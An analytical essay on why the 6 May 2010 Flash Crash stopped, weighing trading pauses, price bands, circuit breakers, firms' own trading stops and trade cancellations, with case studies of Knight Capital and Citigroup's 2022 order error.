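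The arbitrage firms matter most here because they sold shares to match the E-mini contracts they bought, which only moved the selling pressure to the share market. If opportunistic traders hedged all 31,446 contracts this way, they sold about $1.7 billion of shares and funds during the fall, and someone else had to buy them. The investors who finally took on the risk may have been in the share market, and they can't be identified from a study of one futures contract.

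### What a buyer has to know

A bargain hunter has to judge whether a sudden fall is a mistake or a response to news. Suppose an index falls suddenly from 100 to 95. If the fall is a mistake, the index will go back to 100. If it reflects bad news that some traders already know, the index is worth 85. Buying at 95 gains 5 in the first case and loses 10 in the second, so it is profitable on average only if the chance of a mistake is above two thirds. At 90, the chance need only be above one third. A fund that considers both cases equally likely will wait for a price below 92.5. Doubt about the cause therefore makes the price fall further before buyers return.

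On 6 May, the bad news from Europe gave traders plenty of reason to doubt what was behind the selling. Traders in the E-mini could see prices, quantities and the ten nearest price levels on each side of the book, but not who was trading. A fund could see heavy selling but could not know that much of it was one company's hedge.

Cespa and Vives (2026), in *Market opacity and fragility*, model how a shortage of liquidity can turn into a rout when traders don't understand the initial imbalance. Some traders have to sell early, and others who arrive later could buy their contracts. According to a summary by IESE, the business school, the later traders would absorb some of the selling if they understood the imbalance. If they don't, they become cautious or speculate in less helpful ways. Trading gets more expensive, and in the model this can make people who need liquidity demand more of it, which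 makes it scarcer still. The same market can then settle into either a calm state or a rout. Cespa and Vives find that it helps to let traders see more of the order flow or to have more dealers who are always present. In their account, a market's design therefore affects how readily buyers return.

Kirilenko and colleagues asked in 2010 why the buyers had taken so long and demanded such a large discount, and they offered three guesses. Some fundamental buyers may not have been able to tell an economic shock from a problem inside the market. Opportunistic traders may already have bought a lot as prices slid earlier in the day. Those who wanted to hedge may not have been able to do so quickly, because other markets were volatile and slower. Menkveld and Yueshen's work gives the last guess some support. They argue that the usual price link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during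 the crash, in which case an arbitrage firm couldn't rely on one to offset the other. Testing all three guesses would take data on every trader in every related market, and Kirilenko and colleagues had only E-mini data.

Lack of money is a less likely reason for the missing buyers in the futures market. The 33,934 contracts in the gap were worth about $1.8 billion, but a speculator had to put down only $5,625 for each, or about $190 million in total. A further fall of 5% would have cost the buyers about $90 million. Large funds could have found these sums that afternoon, so the missing buyers probably lacked confidence more than cash. Buyers of shares generally need more money up front, and in a wider crisis a fund that is selling holdings to cover losses elsewhere may be unable to afford even the small deposit on an E-mini contract.

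## The view that trading pauses stop the fall

A rival explanation is that the five-second pause in E-mini trading did much to stop the fall. On this view, plenty of traders were ready to buy near 1,056 points but couldn't do so safely while the price was dropping several points a second. CME Group argued in October 2010 that the pause let them provide "much needed liquidity" and so led to the rally. The joint advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. US regulators have since approved new pauses for single shares and tightened the triggers for pausing the whole market.

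### How the five-second pause works

The CME's rule, called Stop Logic Functionality, guards against a chain of stop-loss orders in which each sale triggers the next. Suppose the E-mini last traded at 1,060, and investors have placed stop-loss orders for 300 contracts at 1,059 and 400 at 1,056. A small sale at 1,059 triggers the first 300. Few bids remain, so selling those contracts would take the price to 1,056 and trigger the other 400, some of which would sell at 1,051. The exchange's computer checks for such a chain before it executes the orders. In 2010, the rule allowed a chain to move the E-mini by up to six points in either direction. The chain in this example would move the price nine points, so the computer stops matching orders.

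Kirilenko and colleagues describe how the market then enters what the CME calls a "reserve state", in which traders can enter, change or withdraw orders but no trades take place. This lasted five seconds in the E-mini and up to 20 seconds in other contracts. The exchange then reopens with an auction, the same procedure that starts each trading day, and goes back to matching orders one by one.

The table shows how the auction could set a price in this example. The 700 contracts from the stop-loss orders are for sale at any price, and other traders have added orders during the pause.

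| Possible price | Contracts wanted at this price | Contracts for sale at this price | Contracts that would trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,060 | 200 | 1,400 | 200 |
| 1,058 | 600 | 1,400 | 600 |
| 1,056 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,054 | 1,700 | 700 | 700 |

More contracts can trade at 1,056 than at any other price, so everyone trades at that price, including the buyers who had offered 1,060. The owners of the stop-loss orders get 1,056 for all 700 contracts, whereas some would have got only 1,051 without the pause.

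This rule can fail to stop a plunge made up of ordinary sell orders, which is probably why the E-mini could drop 12.75 points, more than twice the six-point range, in the half second just before the pause. The pause came after the E-mini had fallen 5%, so it can be credited only with preventing a further fall and perhaps with starting the recovery.

### Why stopping the market might help

A pause interrupts the chain of stop-loss selling because the price can't fall and trigger more orders while nobody is trading. Traders whose orders were already triggered still have to sell, but the auction lets them sell to all the waiting buyers at once.

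A pause also makes bidding safer. Someone who bids 1,056 in a plunging market may buy a contract just before the price drops to 1,054, losing $100. Faster traders can sell to that bidder before the bidder can withdraw the bid. Each buyer therefore has a reason to let others go first, and if they all wait, there are no bids in the order book. During a pause, nobody can sell to them, and they can see other bids arriving before they commit.

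Traders do seem to use pauses this way. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, studied order books on the US exchange Nasdaq. Traders normally cancel more than 80% of their limit orders, but they cancelled only about 70% of those placed during a pause. More than half of the orders placed during a pause were still in the book when trading resumed, so most were probably genuine offers to trade.

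The evidence from the E-mini is mixed. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade body, CFTC staff told the advisory committee in May 2010 that spreads quickly returned to normal after the pause but that the order book remained much thinner than before. Small trades were therefore cheap again, but a large seller still had few visible bids to sell to. This fits the finding that buyers in the recovery accepted sellers' offers instead of posting bids. The pause may have given them the confidence to do so.

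### The rules built since 2010

In June 2010 US regulators approved a five-minute trading pause for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), the rule halted large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of a single erroneous trade, and the reopening auctions worked poorly.

From 2013 the exchanges replaced the earlier pause rule with price bands, under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. The band for most large companies' shares is 5% on either side of the average price over the last five minutes, and it is wider for many smaller ones. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. When the lowest offer falls to the bottom of the band, buyers have 15 seconds to take the shares on offer there. If they don't, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and then holds an auction.

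The old rule stopped trading only after the price had moved too far, whereas a price band also blocks trades outside it. With a 5% band, Accenture's shares could not have fallen from $39.98 to one cent on 6 May 2010. The price would have reached the edge of the band at about $38, and trading would have paused unless buyers had stepped in. Bands have also caused trouble, most of all on 24 August 2015, when they paused trading in hundreds of funds.

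The bands remain in force, and the exchanges are extending them to overnight trading. The committee that runs the plan reviewed its performance in LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* and saw no need to recalibrate the bands. In 2026 the SEC approved separate overnight protections because several exchanges plan to open at night. These will apply between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. The exchanges explain in their LULD Plan proposal that they will start with one set of overnight bands and use data they collect on night trading to design a second. They argue that sudden moves like the Flash Crash may be more likely at night.

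Market-wide pauses are older, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) traces them to the presidential commission that investigated the October 1987 crash. Under the present rule, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither pause applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. An exchange rule filing published in the Federal Register in March 2026 includes both the market-wide pauses and the price bands.

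No market-wide pause took place on 6 May 2010. The Dow fell 9.2%, short of the 10% fall then needed to trigger the first pause, according to IEX (2020), a US share exchange. IEX reports a consensus that a pause would have been better, and regulators later lowered the trigger.

The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point that day, so the present rule would have halted share trading from shortly before the low until about 3:00 p.m. The halt would have prevented most of the one-cent trades, but it would also have kept investors out of the market during the minutes when prices recovered.

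### March 2020

The market-wide rule had its first real test in March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic hit share prices and the S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the first three days, prices rose slightly when trading resumed, then fell again and closed lower still, according to Westlaw Journal (2020). On 18 March they also rose slightly after the pause, and the index closed just over 5% down. Pauses in single shares became common too, with more than 28% of the shares listed on the two main US exchanges having at least one that month, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

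The pauses did not stop prices from falling, but this is weak evidence against them. The pandemic gave investors good reason to value shares less that month, and a pause in trading can't reduce a pandemic's economic damage. A fairer test is whether trading became more orderly.

WFE, the trade body for the world's stock exchanges, concluded that trading pauses worked on the whole. Investment Executive reported that after trading resumed, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, although spreads widened. WFE's members run the pauses, so they have an interest in a favourable verdict, but another study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, reaches a similar conclusion. It compares trading after the pauses with a control group and finds that prices were more volatile and spreads widened just after reopening, but that investors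 bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

WFE also found that traders who normally supply liquidity were more reluctant to return after a market-wide pause than after a pause in a single share. One likely reason is that a 7% fall in the whole market is less often an accident than a sudden fall in one share.

### Do pauses calm single shares?

Pauses in single shares are frequent enough to study statistically, but simply comparing paused shares with others would be misleading. Exchanges pause shares whose prices are already moving sharply, so paused shares will look volatile even if pauses calm them.

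Hautsch and Horvath compared trading pauses with sharp price moves in the same shares before pauses existed. Of the 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, they kept the 195 with enough trading before and after. They then found 1,755 occasions between January 2009 and May 2010 when those shares had moved more than 5% in five minutes, and measured how much more trading conditions changed around a pause than around these earlier moves.

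The results did not support the view that a pause calms a market. Volatility after a pause was about twice as high as in the comparison cases and stayed high for about half an hour. Spreads were about 20% wider for an hour. But traders also placed more orders against the direction of the price move, as supporters of pauses would expect. Hautsch and Horvath kept their main conclusion in the version published in 2019, which was that pauses help traders find a price while the market is stopped but cause extra volatility afterward.

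When a falling share reopened, its price typically settled close to where it had been when the pause began, so the fall had stopped but not reversed, although individual cases varied widely. In earlier falls without a pause, prices had also settled near the level they reached within minutes. Many of the falls might therefore have stopped without the rule.

The pauses may not have caused all the extra volatility. The first version of the rule paused a share only after a 10% move, while shares could enter the comparison group after moving just over 5%, so some of the paused shares had probably suffered larger shocks. Spreads in the paused shares were also about 10% wider some 45 minutes before the pause. Hautsch and Horvath think traders were anticipating the pause, but the rule depended only on the last five minutes of prices, so traders had little reason to expect one that far ahead. It seems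 at least as likely that these shares were already in more trouble than the comparison group.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found the opposite result in Tokyo. The Tokyo Stock Exchange sets the trigger in yen instead of as a percentage. A limit of 30 yen, for example, is 3% of a 1,000-yen share but 2% of a 1,500-yen share. The second share is therefore more likely to be paused after the same percentage move, for a reason unrelated to how troubled the company is. Kasahara and Yamada used these differences to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the shock that triggered it.

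The study covered the 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to early 2021, with about 873,000 daily observations. In a simple comparison, paused shares were more volatile, but after accounting for the trigger distances, the study found that a pause reduced volatility over the next 30 minutes by about 31% and narrowed spreads. During pauses, traders placed large limit orders against the price move, many at prices good enough to push the price back. On average, about 14% of the initial move had reversed by the time trading resumed.

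Toyota's opening on 13 March 2020 shows how this works. Its shares had last closed at 6,309 yen, and the orders waiting at 9:00 a.m. would have opened them at 5,850 yen. The exchange delayed the opening and widened the permitted price range every three minutes, and new buy orders arrived. Trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen.

The Tokyo study's method is more convincing, but the Nasdaq cases are closer to a flash event. Almost all the pauses in the Tokyo study came at the morning opening, after traders had all night to consider the news, and the triggers were price moves of only about 1.5% to 3%. The benefit was also smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, and smaller still when the whole market was falling, so pauses seem to work least well in conditions like those of 6 May 2010.

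Older European evidence is divided too. Hautsch and Horvath cite a study of the German trading system Xetra in which prices became less uncertain after an interruption, and a Spanish study in which trading stayed unusually heavy and volatile for up to two hours. The Spanish study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interruptions caused this.

### Nine simulated crashes

A simulation can repeat a crash under different rules. In *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*, Lee, Cheng and Koh simulated a market with three shares, each traded on two exchanges, and an index based on them. Their trading programs included market makers, 27 programs that followed price trends, 18 that placed random orders and 9 that did cross-market arbitrage. Four others began selling heavily once the larger exchange slowed down, and three acted as stop-loss orders, selling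 when a share fell below 60% of its starting price. Each run covered 15 minutes of trading.

In the base case, the two exchanges slowed trading at different but overlapping times, much as some share exchanges did in 2010. Lee and colleagues then tried limiting each trader's holdings and hiding new quotes during the slowdown, but neither helped. Price limits helped much more. They blocked trades more than a set percentage below a base price, which the program updated every minute.

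| Price limit | Largest single drop in the index | Drops of 10% or more | Highest index value | Lowest index value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base case) | 82% | 60 | 154.1 | 19.5 |
| 40% | 40% | 28 | 154.1 | 33.1 |
| 30% | 43% | 23 | 127.2 | 31.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 12 | 141.5 | 50.5 |
| 10% | 15% | 2 | 142.5 | 98.9 |

The second column appears to measure one uninterrupted drop, since Lee and colleagues give only 1% for the real E-mini, which fell much further over the whole half-hour. By that measure, even the 40% limit halved the drop. But under that limit the index still lost more than three quarters of its value from its highest point to its lowest, because each new base price let it fall again. Only the 10% limit kept the whole fall to about 31%.

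Lee and colleagues nevertheless preferred limits of 20% to 30%. They thought the 10% limit intervened needlessly, and two of the three shares had more drops of 10% or more under that limit than in the base case.

The results are too erratic to show which limit works best. One share never dropped more than 2% at a time in the base case but dropped 96% with the 40% limit, which suggests that chance made a large difference between runs. The simulated crash was also far deeper than the real one. The study is more useful as a warning that slowing trading on one exchange while another carries on can make a crash worse. In its first run, prices collapsed when the exchanges slowed down and again around the time they returned to normal speed.

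### The magnet effect

The most serious objection is that traders who expect a pause will rush to sell before it starts. Their selling pushes the price towards the trigger, so the rule helps cause the fall it was meant to stop. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang showed that it can arise even if nobody panics. Their model has two investors, one usually more optimistic about the value of shares than the other. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more shares. In normal trading, the share price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by how much of the total wealth each one owns:

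price = w × optimist's valuation + (1 − w) × pessimist's valuation

Here w is the fraction of the wealth that the optimist owns. If the optimist owns 90% of the wealth and values a share at $100, while the pessimist values the share at $90, the price is $99.

Now suppose the market will close if the price falls to a set level. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares can normally keep the debt under control by selling some as the price falls. The investor can't do this while the market is closed, and a large fall could then make it impossible to repay the debt. The optimist therefore has to clear the debt before the market closes. The pessimist must be willing to hold the shares the optimist sells, so the closing price has to match the pessimist's valuation of $90, even though the pessimist owns only a tenth of the wealth.

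Both investors can foresee this, so the optimist starts selling as the trigger approaches. The price falls faster, becomes more volatile and is more likely to reach the trigger. The effect is stronger when the pessimist is less wealthy. If each investor owned half the wealth, the normal price would be $95, so the drop to $90 would be $5 instead of $9.

The model doesn't show that market-wide pauses do more harm than good, because it assumes a market that works perfectly and leaves nothing for a pause to repair. Even so, a pause in the model makes very large price swings within a day less likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the finished paper by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), allows for some benefit. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), a pause can leave investors better or worse off, depending on whether they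 trade mainly to share risks or to speculate irrationally.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* also describes a test of the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. When the market was closer to triggering a pause, volatility and trading volume were higher, sharp falls were more likely, and volatility rose faster as the remaining distance shrank. These results fit the model, but a market close to a 7% fall is already falling sharply, so it's hard to know how much of the turmoil came from fear of the pause.

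In China, trading pauses failed to stop two market falls in January 2016. After large price swings in 2015, the regulator had introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index hit both triggers, with seven minutes of trading between them. It hit both again on 7 January, when the market reopened from its pause at 9:57 a.m. and closed for the day three minutes later, according to Liu (2023). That session lasted half an hour, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

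*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the pauses delayed price discovery and increased volatility. The speed of the second fall on each day looks like a magnet effect. After a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next morning, so they had a strong reason to sell at once.

The United States had a milder version of the same problem on 27 October 1997. Trading paused for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m., after the Dow had fallen 350 points, or about 4.5%. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, and the market closed early. Prices stabilised the next day. In response, regulators widened the triggers and changed them from points to percentages.

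Evidence from March 2020 is mixed. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine market-wide pauses in six countries and found that prices moved much faster just before the trigger. WFE's researchers, who studied only the US pauses, found evidence against a magnet effect, according to the release published by DerivSource. Kasahara and Yamada also found no such effect in Tokyo, but they note that traders may have more reason to hurry during the day than at the opening.

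### Why the trigger and the length matter

Supporters of pauses can reply that the magnet effect is mainly caused by badly chosen triggers. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that a trigger should depend on how much a market normally moves. A 5% fall is rare for an index that typically moves 1% a day, but it is only twice the usual move for one that typically moves 2.5%, as an index might in a troubled year. Ordinary bad news will then often bring the index close to the trigger. China's market was more volatile than that of the United States, yet China chose a tighter trigger.

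A trigger that traders can't easily foresee should also attract less selling. Everyone can see how close the S&P 500 is to the 7% fall that halts trading. But the CME's five-second pause depends on stop-loss orders, which other traders can't see in the order book, so they could hardly have rushed to sell before it on 6 May 2010. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes another solution, basing the trigger on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

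Shorter pauses give investors less reason to leave the market beforehand. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the market stays closed until the end of the trading period, so investors cannot change their holdings. Real pauses are much shorter. If prices move randomly at a steady pace, the typical change over a period grows with the square root of its length. By that measure, a 15-minute pause is about 13 times as risky as a five-second one.

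But a pause can also be too short. The joint advisory committee warned that five seconds might not be enough after a major news event, according to FOW. That is long enough for programs to cancel and replace their orders, but too short for a fund manager to find out what has happened. Hautsch and Horvath found that traders on Nasdaq moved most of their orders soon after a pause began, and they concluded that having a pause matters more than its exact length. However, the pauses they studied all lasted five minutes, so they could not compare long ones with short ones. Tokyo's pauses have no fixed length. They end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, and the median pause at the opening lasted three minutes.

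Chen also advises regulators to look for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the size of the fall. Chen saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020 and thinks the US market would probably have been fine without the pauses. The CME's rule is closer to this advice than the market-wide rule. It did not stop the E-mini earlier on 6 May 2010, when prices were falling on bad news from Europe, but it paused trading once a chain of stop-loss orders was about to execute in a nearly empty order book.

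## The view that firms contain losses by stopping their own trading

Trading firms can also stop trading without waiting for the exchange to act. Many switched off their programs on 6 May 2010, and some observers think this did much to limit the damage. A firm that keeps buying in a crash may run out of money and fail to pay the traders and lenders it owes. If it stops in time, it can absorb its losses and still be in business when prices recover.

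When a market maker stops trading, the market also loses a buyer. Prices then fall further and more people sell at bad prices, which worsens the first two kinds of damage, but the third kind, losses that spread from firm to firm, becomes less likely. Evidence that the stops deepened the crash therefore doesn't refute the view, but the firms' survival doesn't show that the stops were harmless either.

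### Why a firm stops when others need it to buy

Suppose ten market makers have $20 million of capital each, and each bids for 100,000 shares at every whole dollar below $100. An investor then sells 8 million shares regardless of price. The ten firms have bought 5 million of them once their bids at $95 are filled. The table shows what happens if some firms stop there and nobody else bids. The losses are paper losses, measured at the lowest price.

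| Firms still buying below $95 | Lowest price | Loss for each firm that keeps buying | Loss for each firm that stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $92 | $2.8 million | |
| 5 | $89 | $5.5 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $80 | $19 million | $8.5 million |
| 1 | $65 | $59.5 million | $16 million |
| 0 | No bids left | | Depends on where buyers return |

When prices reach their low, a firm that stopped trading has always lost less than one that continued. But each firm that stops increases the losses of all the others, including those that stopped earlier. If only two buyers remained, they would barely survive, and a single remaining buyer would lose about three times its capital. A market maker that sees the others leaving therefore has good reason to leave too.

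If the price returned to $100, the lone buyer would make $63 million, and a firm that stopped at $95 would make only $1.5 million. The prospect of such a profit draws buyers back in a crash, but a firm can collect it only if it survives the low, and at $65 it can't know that the price will rebound.

Prices rebounded on 6 May, so many of the firms that stopped trading probably missed a profit. Stopping protected them in case prices did not recover. The rebound also makes it hard to tell how many failures the stops prevented, because a firm that kept buying as prices fell and held its position for half an hour might have been fine.

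### What firms' systems did on 6 May 2010

CFTC and SEC staff asked firms why their programs had stopped. Many programs had a price trigger, which halts trading when a security or an index moves more than a set amount. Others stopped when the firm's holdings or its losses for the day reached a limit. Some firms also doubted their data. A price that falls 10% in a minute may be real or may come from a faulty or delayed feed, and a program that trades on a false price can lose money on every order.

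Before restarting a trading program, staff checked the data, the firm's positions and whether its computers could handle the volume. Some worried that exchanges would later cancel one side of their trades. Others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because so many different securities were falling together.

Firms were sensible to check for a faulty data feed or a terrorist attack, but a person needs minutes to rule these out, and that was long enough for Accenture's shares to fall to one cent.

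Of 12 high-frequency firms whose share trading the staff examined, only six scaled back at some point after the broad market reached its low at about 2:45 p.m. Two of those largely stopped trading at about 2:47 and stayed out for the rest of the day. The other four cut their trading sharply for between one and 21 minutes. The remaining six kept trading, but they did not necessarily support prices, since high-frequency firms as a group had been net sellers of shares.

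Firms resumed trading one at a time, as their staff decided that the prices were real and the risks acceptable. Each return probably made the next one easier, because traders trust an order book with several sensible bids more than an empty one. Selling continues while a firm is out, so in this respect a firm's own stop is worse than a trading pause by an exchange.

### Where small investors' orders went

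Internalizers, the dealers who normally fill small investors' orders themselves, worsened the shortage of bids on the exchanges. An internalizer usually buys from one customer and soon sells to another. Its purchases and sales roughly balance, so it handles many orders without holding many shares, and most of the orders never reach an exchange.

That afternoon, small investors sent many more orders to sell than to buy, and an internalizer that filled them all would have built up a large holding of falling shares. CFTC and SEC staff found that some internalizers reached their position limits and filled fewer sell orders while continuing to fill buy orders. Others stopped filling both. They gave much the same reasons as other firms: heavy selling, doubtful data and losses that had reached preset limits.

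Each dealer reduced its own risk by passing its customers' orders to the exchanges, but the risk did not disappear. Suppose a dealer receives customer orders to sell 10,000 shares and to buy 4,000. If it matches the buy orders with sell orders, it sends only the remaining 6,000 shares to an exchange to be sold. But if it already holds too many shares, it may sell its own to the buyers and send all 10,000 of the customers' shares to the exchange, so the buy orders do nothing to support the public price.

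### Knight Capital, which could not stop

Firms' own controls failed in two later accidents. The first was at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its computers sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million, slightly above the $440 million usually quoted.

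The fault came from a software update. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code for it. The code went into Knight's order router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

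The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying the flag started the old function on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter elsewhere in the software without retesting Power Peg. Without a working counter, the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

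The router turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

Knight had warnings but no automatic stop. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it had no effect. Senior staff noticed the positions on a monitoring screen at the opening, but the screen did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high.

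Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight's errors moved prices. In 37 of the shares, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other traders got worse prices as a result and some got better ones, but Knight suffered most. The loss left it short of the capital regulators require, and the following July its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO.

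Knight's case is strong evidence that an automatic stop can protect a firm. Knight lost an average of more than $10 million a minute during the faulty trading, so even a stop after five minutes would probably have saved most of the money. A stop would also have helped other traders. Nobody needed Knight's faulty orders, whereas a market maker that stops trading in a crash removes bids that sellers need.

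A rule requiring such stops was already in force. In November 2010 the SEC had ordered brokers to adopt controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset capital limits. Knight's reviewers concluded that the firm complied after listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked, but they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks quoted prices based on leftover test data, but it fixed only the system involved. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 accident, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

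### Citigroup, which stopped only part of an order

Citigroup's London desk had many more controls, and they caught most of a very large mistake. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator.

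The trader checked one field on the screen, the one that normally shows the basket's value. A price feed was down, so the system had multiplied 58 million by −1 instead of by the index price. The field showed minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million, and the trader continued.

At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most came from soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode all of them with one click. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, produced 65 warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms. The hard blocks applied to each share separately, so they cancelled the largest orders and let the rest through. A last window showed the remaining total,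 about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

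Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of about £62 million.

Sales would not have reached $444 billion even without the blocks, because buyers could never have absorbed that much. Citigroup was also lucky that the trader had chosen a program designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. In 14 minutes, the program therefore sold less than 1% of the orders it had received. An instruction to sell everything immediately would have left much less time to notice the mistake.

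One control suspended an order if the share's price moved more than a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders in the basket. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. A limit on the size of the whole basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, about 1% of the basket's size.

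The staff monitoring the orders did no better than the software. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, its staff called other desks and read the news to find out what was moving the market. Another team emailed them about the problem at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking the desk's positions. The screen showed a fast-growing short position of $800 million instead of a holding of about $1.1 billion. It took several attempts to cancel the orders. The fall in the indexes had lasted only a few minutes, so the cancellation probably came too late to start the recovery. The automatic suspensions may have helped by reducing the selling earlier, but the regulators' notices don't give enough detail about timing to tell.

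Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, even though its original error was far larger. The orders were too different for a precise comparison, but controls that stop only part of a mistake can still be worth having. A complete stop would have helped both Citigroup and the market, as it would have at Knight, because it would have prevented sales that Citigroup did not intend. In 2010, a price limit on Waddell & Reed's program would also have slowed or stopped its selling as prices fell.

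### When market makers leave together

A market maker stopping is different because someone else has to take its place. If one of the ten firms in the earlier example stops, the others can absorb the extra shares at slightly lower prices. But firms that watch the same prices and have similar limits may stop at the same time for the same reason.

Anand and Venkataraman (2016), in *Market conditions, fragility, and the economics of market making*, studied detailed trading records from the Toronto Stock Exchange and found that market makers cut back in unison when conditions were unfavourable, both within a single share and across different shares. This also happened in large companies' shares and among the more active traders. Dealers pulled back during the 2014 Treasury event too, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to shares.

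Volatility alone does not seem to make market makers stop trading. In Toronto, they participated more in more volatile shares and earned higher profits from them, even after allowing for trading volume and other conditions. Price swings give a market maker more chances to earn the spread, as long as it knows roughly what a share is worth. This suggests that on 6 May the loss of confidence in prices may have mattered more than the size of the swings, although market makers' behaviour during ordinary volatility in Toronto is a poor guide to their behaviour in a crash.

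Doubt about prices may matter more now that markets depend less on traditional dealers. According to IESE, hedge funds and portfolio managers can also supply liquidity when they have enough information. These newer suppliers add depth on most days, but some may pull back when they can't interpret what is happening, which may be when market makers also stop trading.

On 6 May other investors were buying the E-mini heavily, so it could recover even though many of its market makers had stopped trading. In the shares and funds that traded at absurd prices, too few others replaced the market makers, and sellers lost a lot of money because those firms had withdrawn.

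One remedy is to require a particular firm to stay in the market. Toronto has such designated market makers, and in the 2012 draft of the Toronto study they partly made up for the shortage when other market makers withdrew together. But a duty to quote is of little use if a firm can meet it with a stub quote, priced far from the market, as firms could in the United States in 2010. A duty to buy at realistic prices is expensive in a large crash, when the designated firm could end up like the last buyer in the table, which had lost three times its capital by the time the price reached $65.

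## The view that cancelling trades limited the harm

Exchanges can also deal with absurd prices afterward by cancelling trades as clearly erroneous, which returns the shares to the seller and the money to the buyer. People who sold Accenture at one cent on 6 May 2010 still owned their shares that evening because of this. Some observers therefore credit the cancellations with keeping the damage small.

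The cancellations came too late to slow the fall in prices. But if the losses they undid would have bankrupted a firm, the cancellations kept those losses from spreading to other firms.

### The 60% rule

As the markets closed on 6 May, officials from the share exchanges worked out a common standard for cancelling trades, SEC chair Mary Schapiro told Congress five days later (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*). The exchanges and FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the last price at or before 2:40. Several options exchanges cancelled some of their own trades the next day.

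The threshold was unusually high. For an error in one or a few securities, exchanges typically cancelled trades 10% to 20% away from the earlier price.

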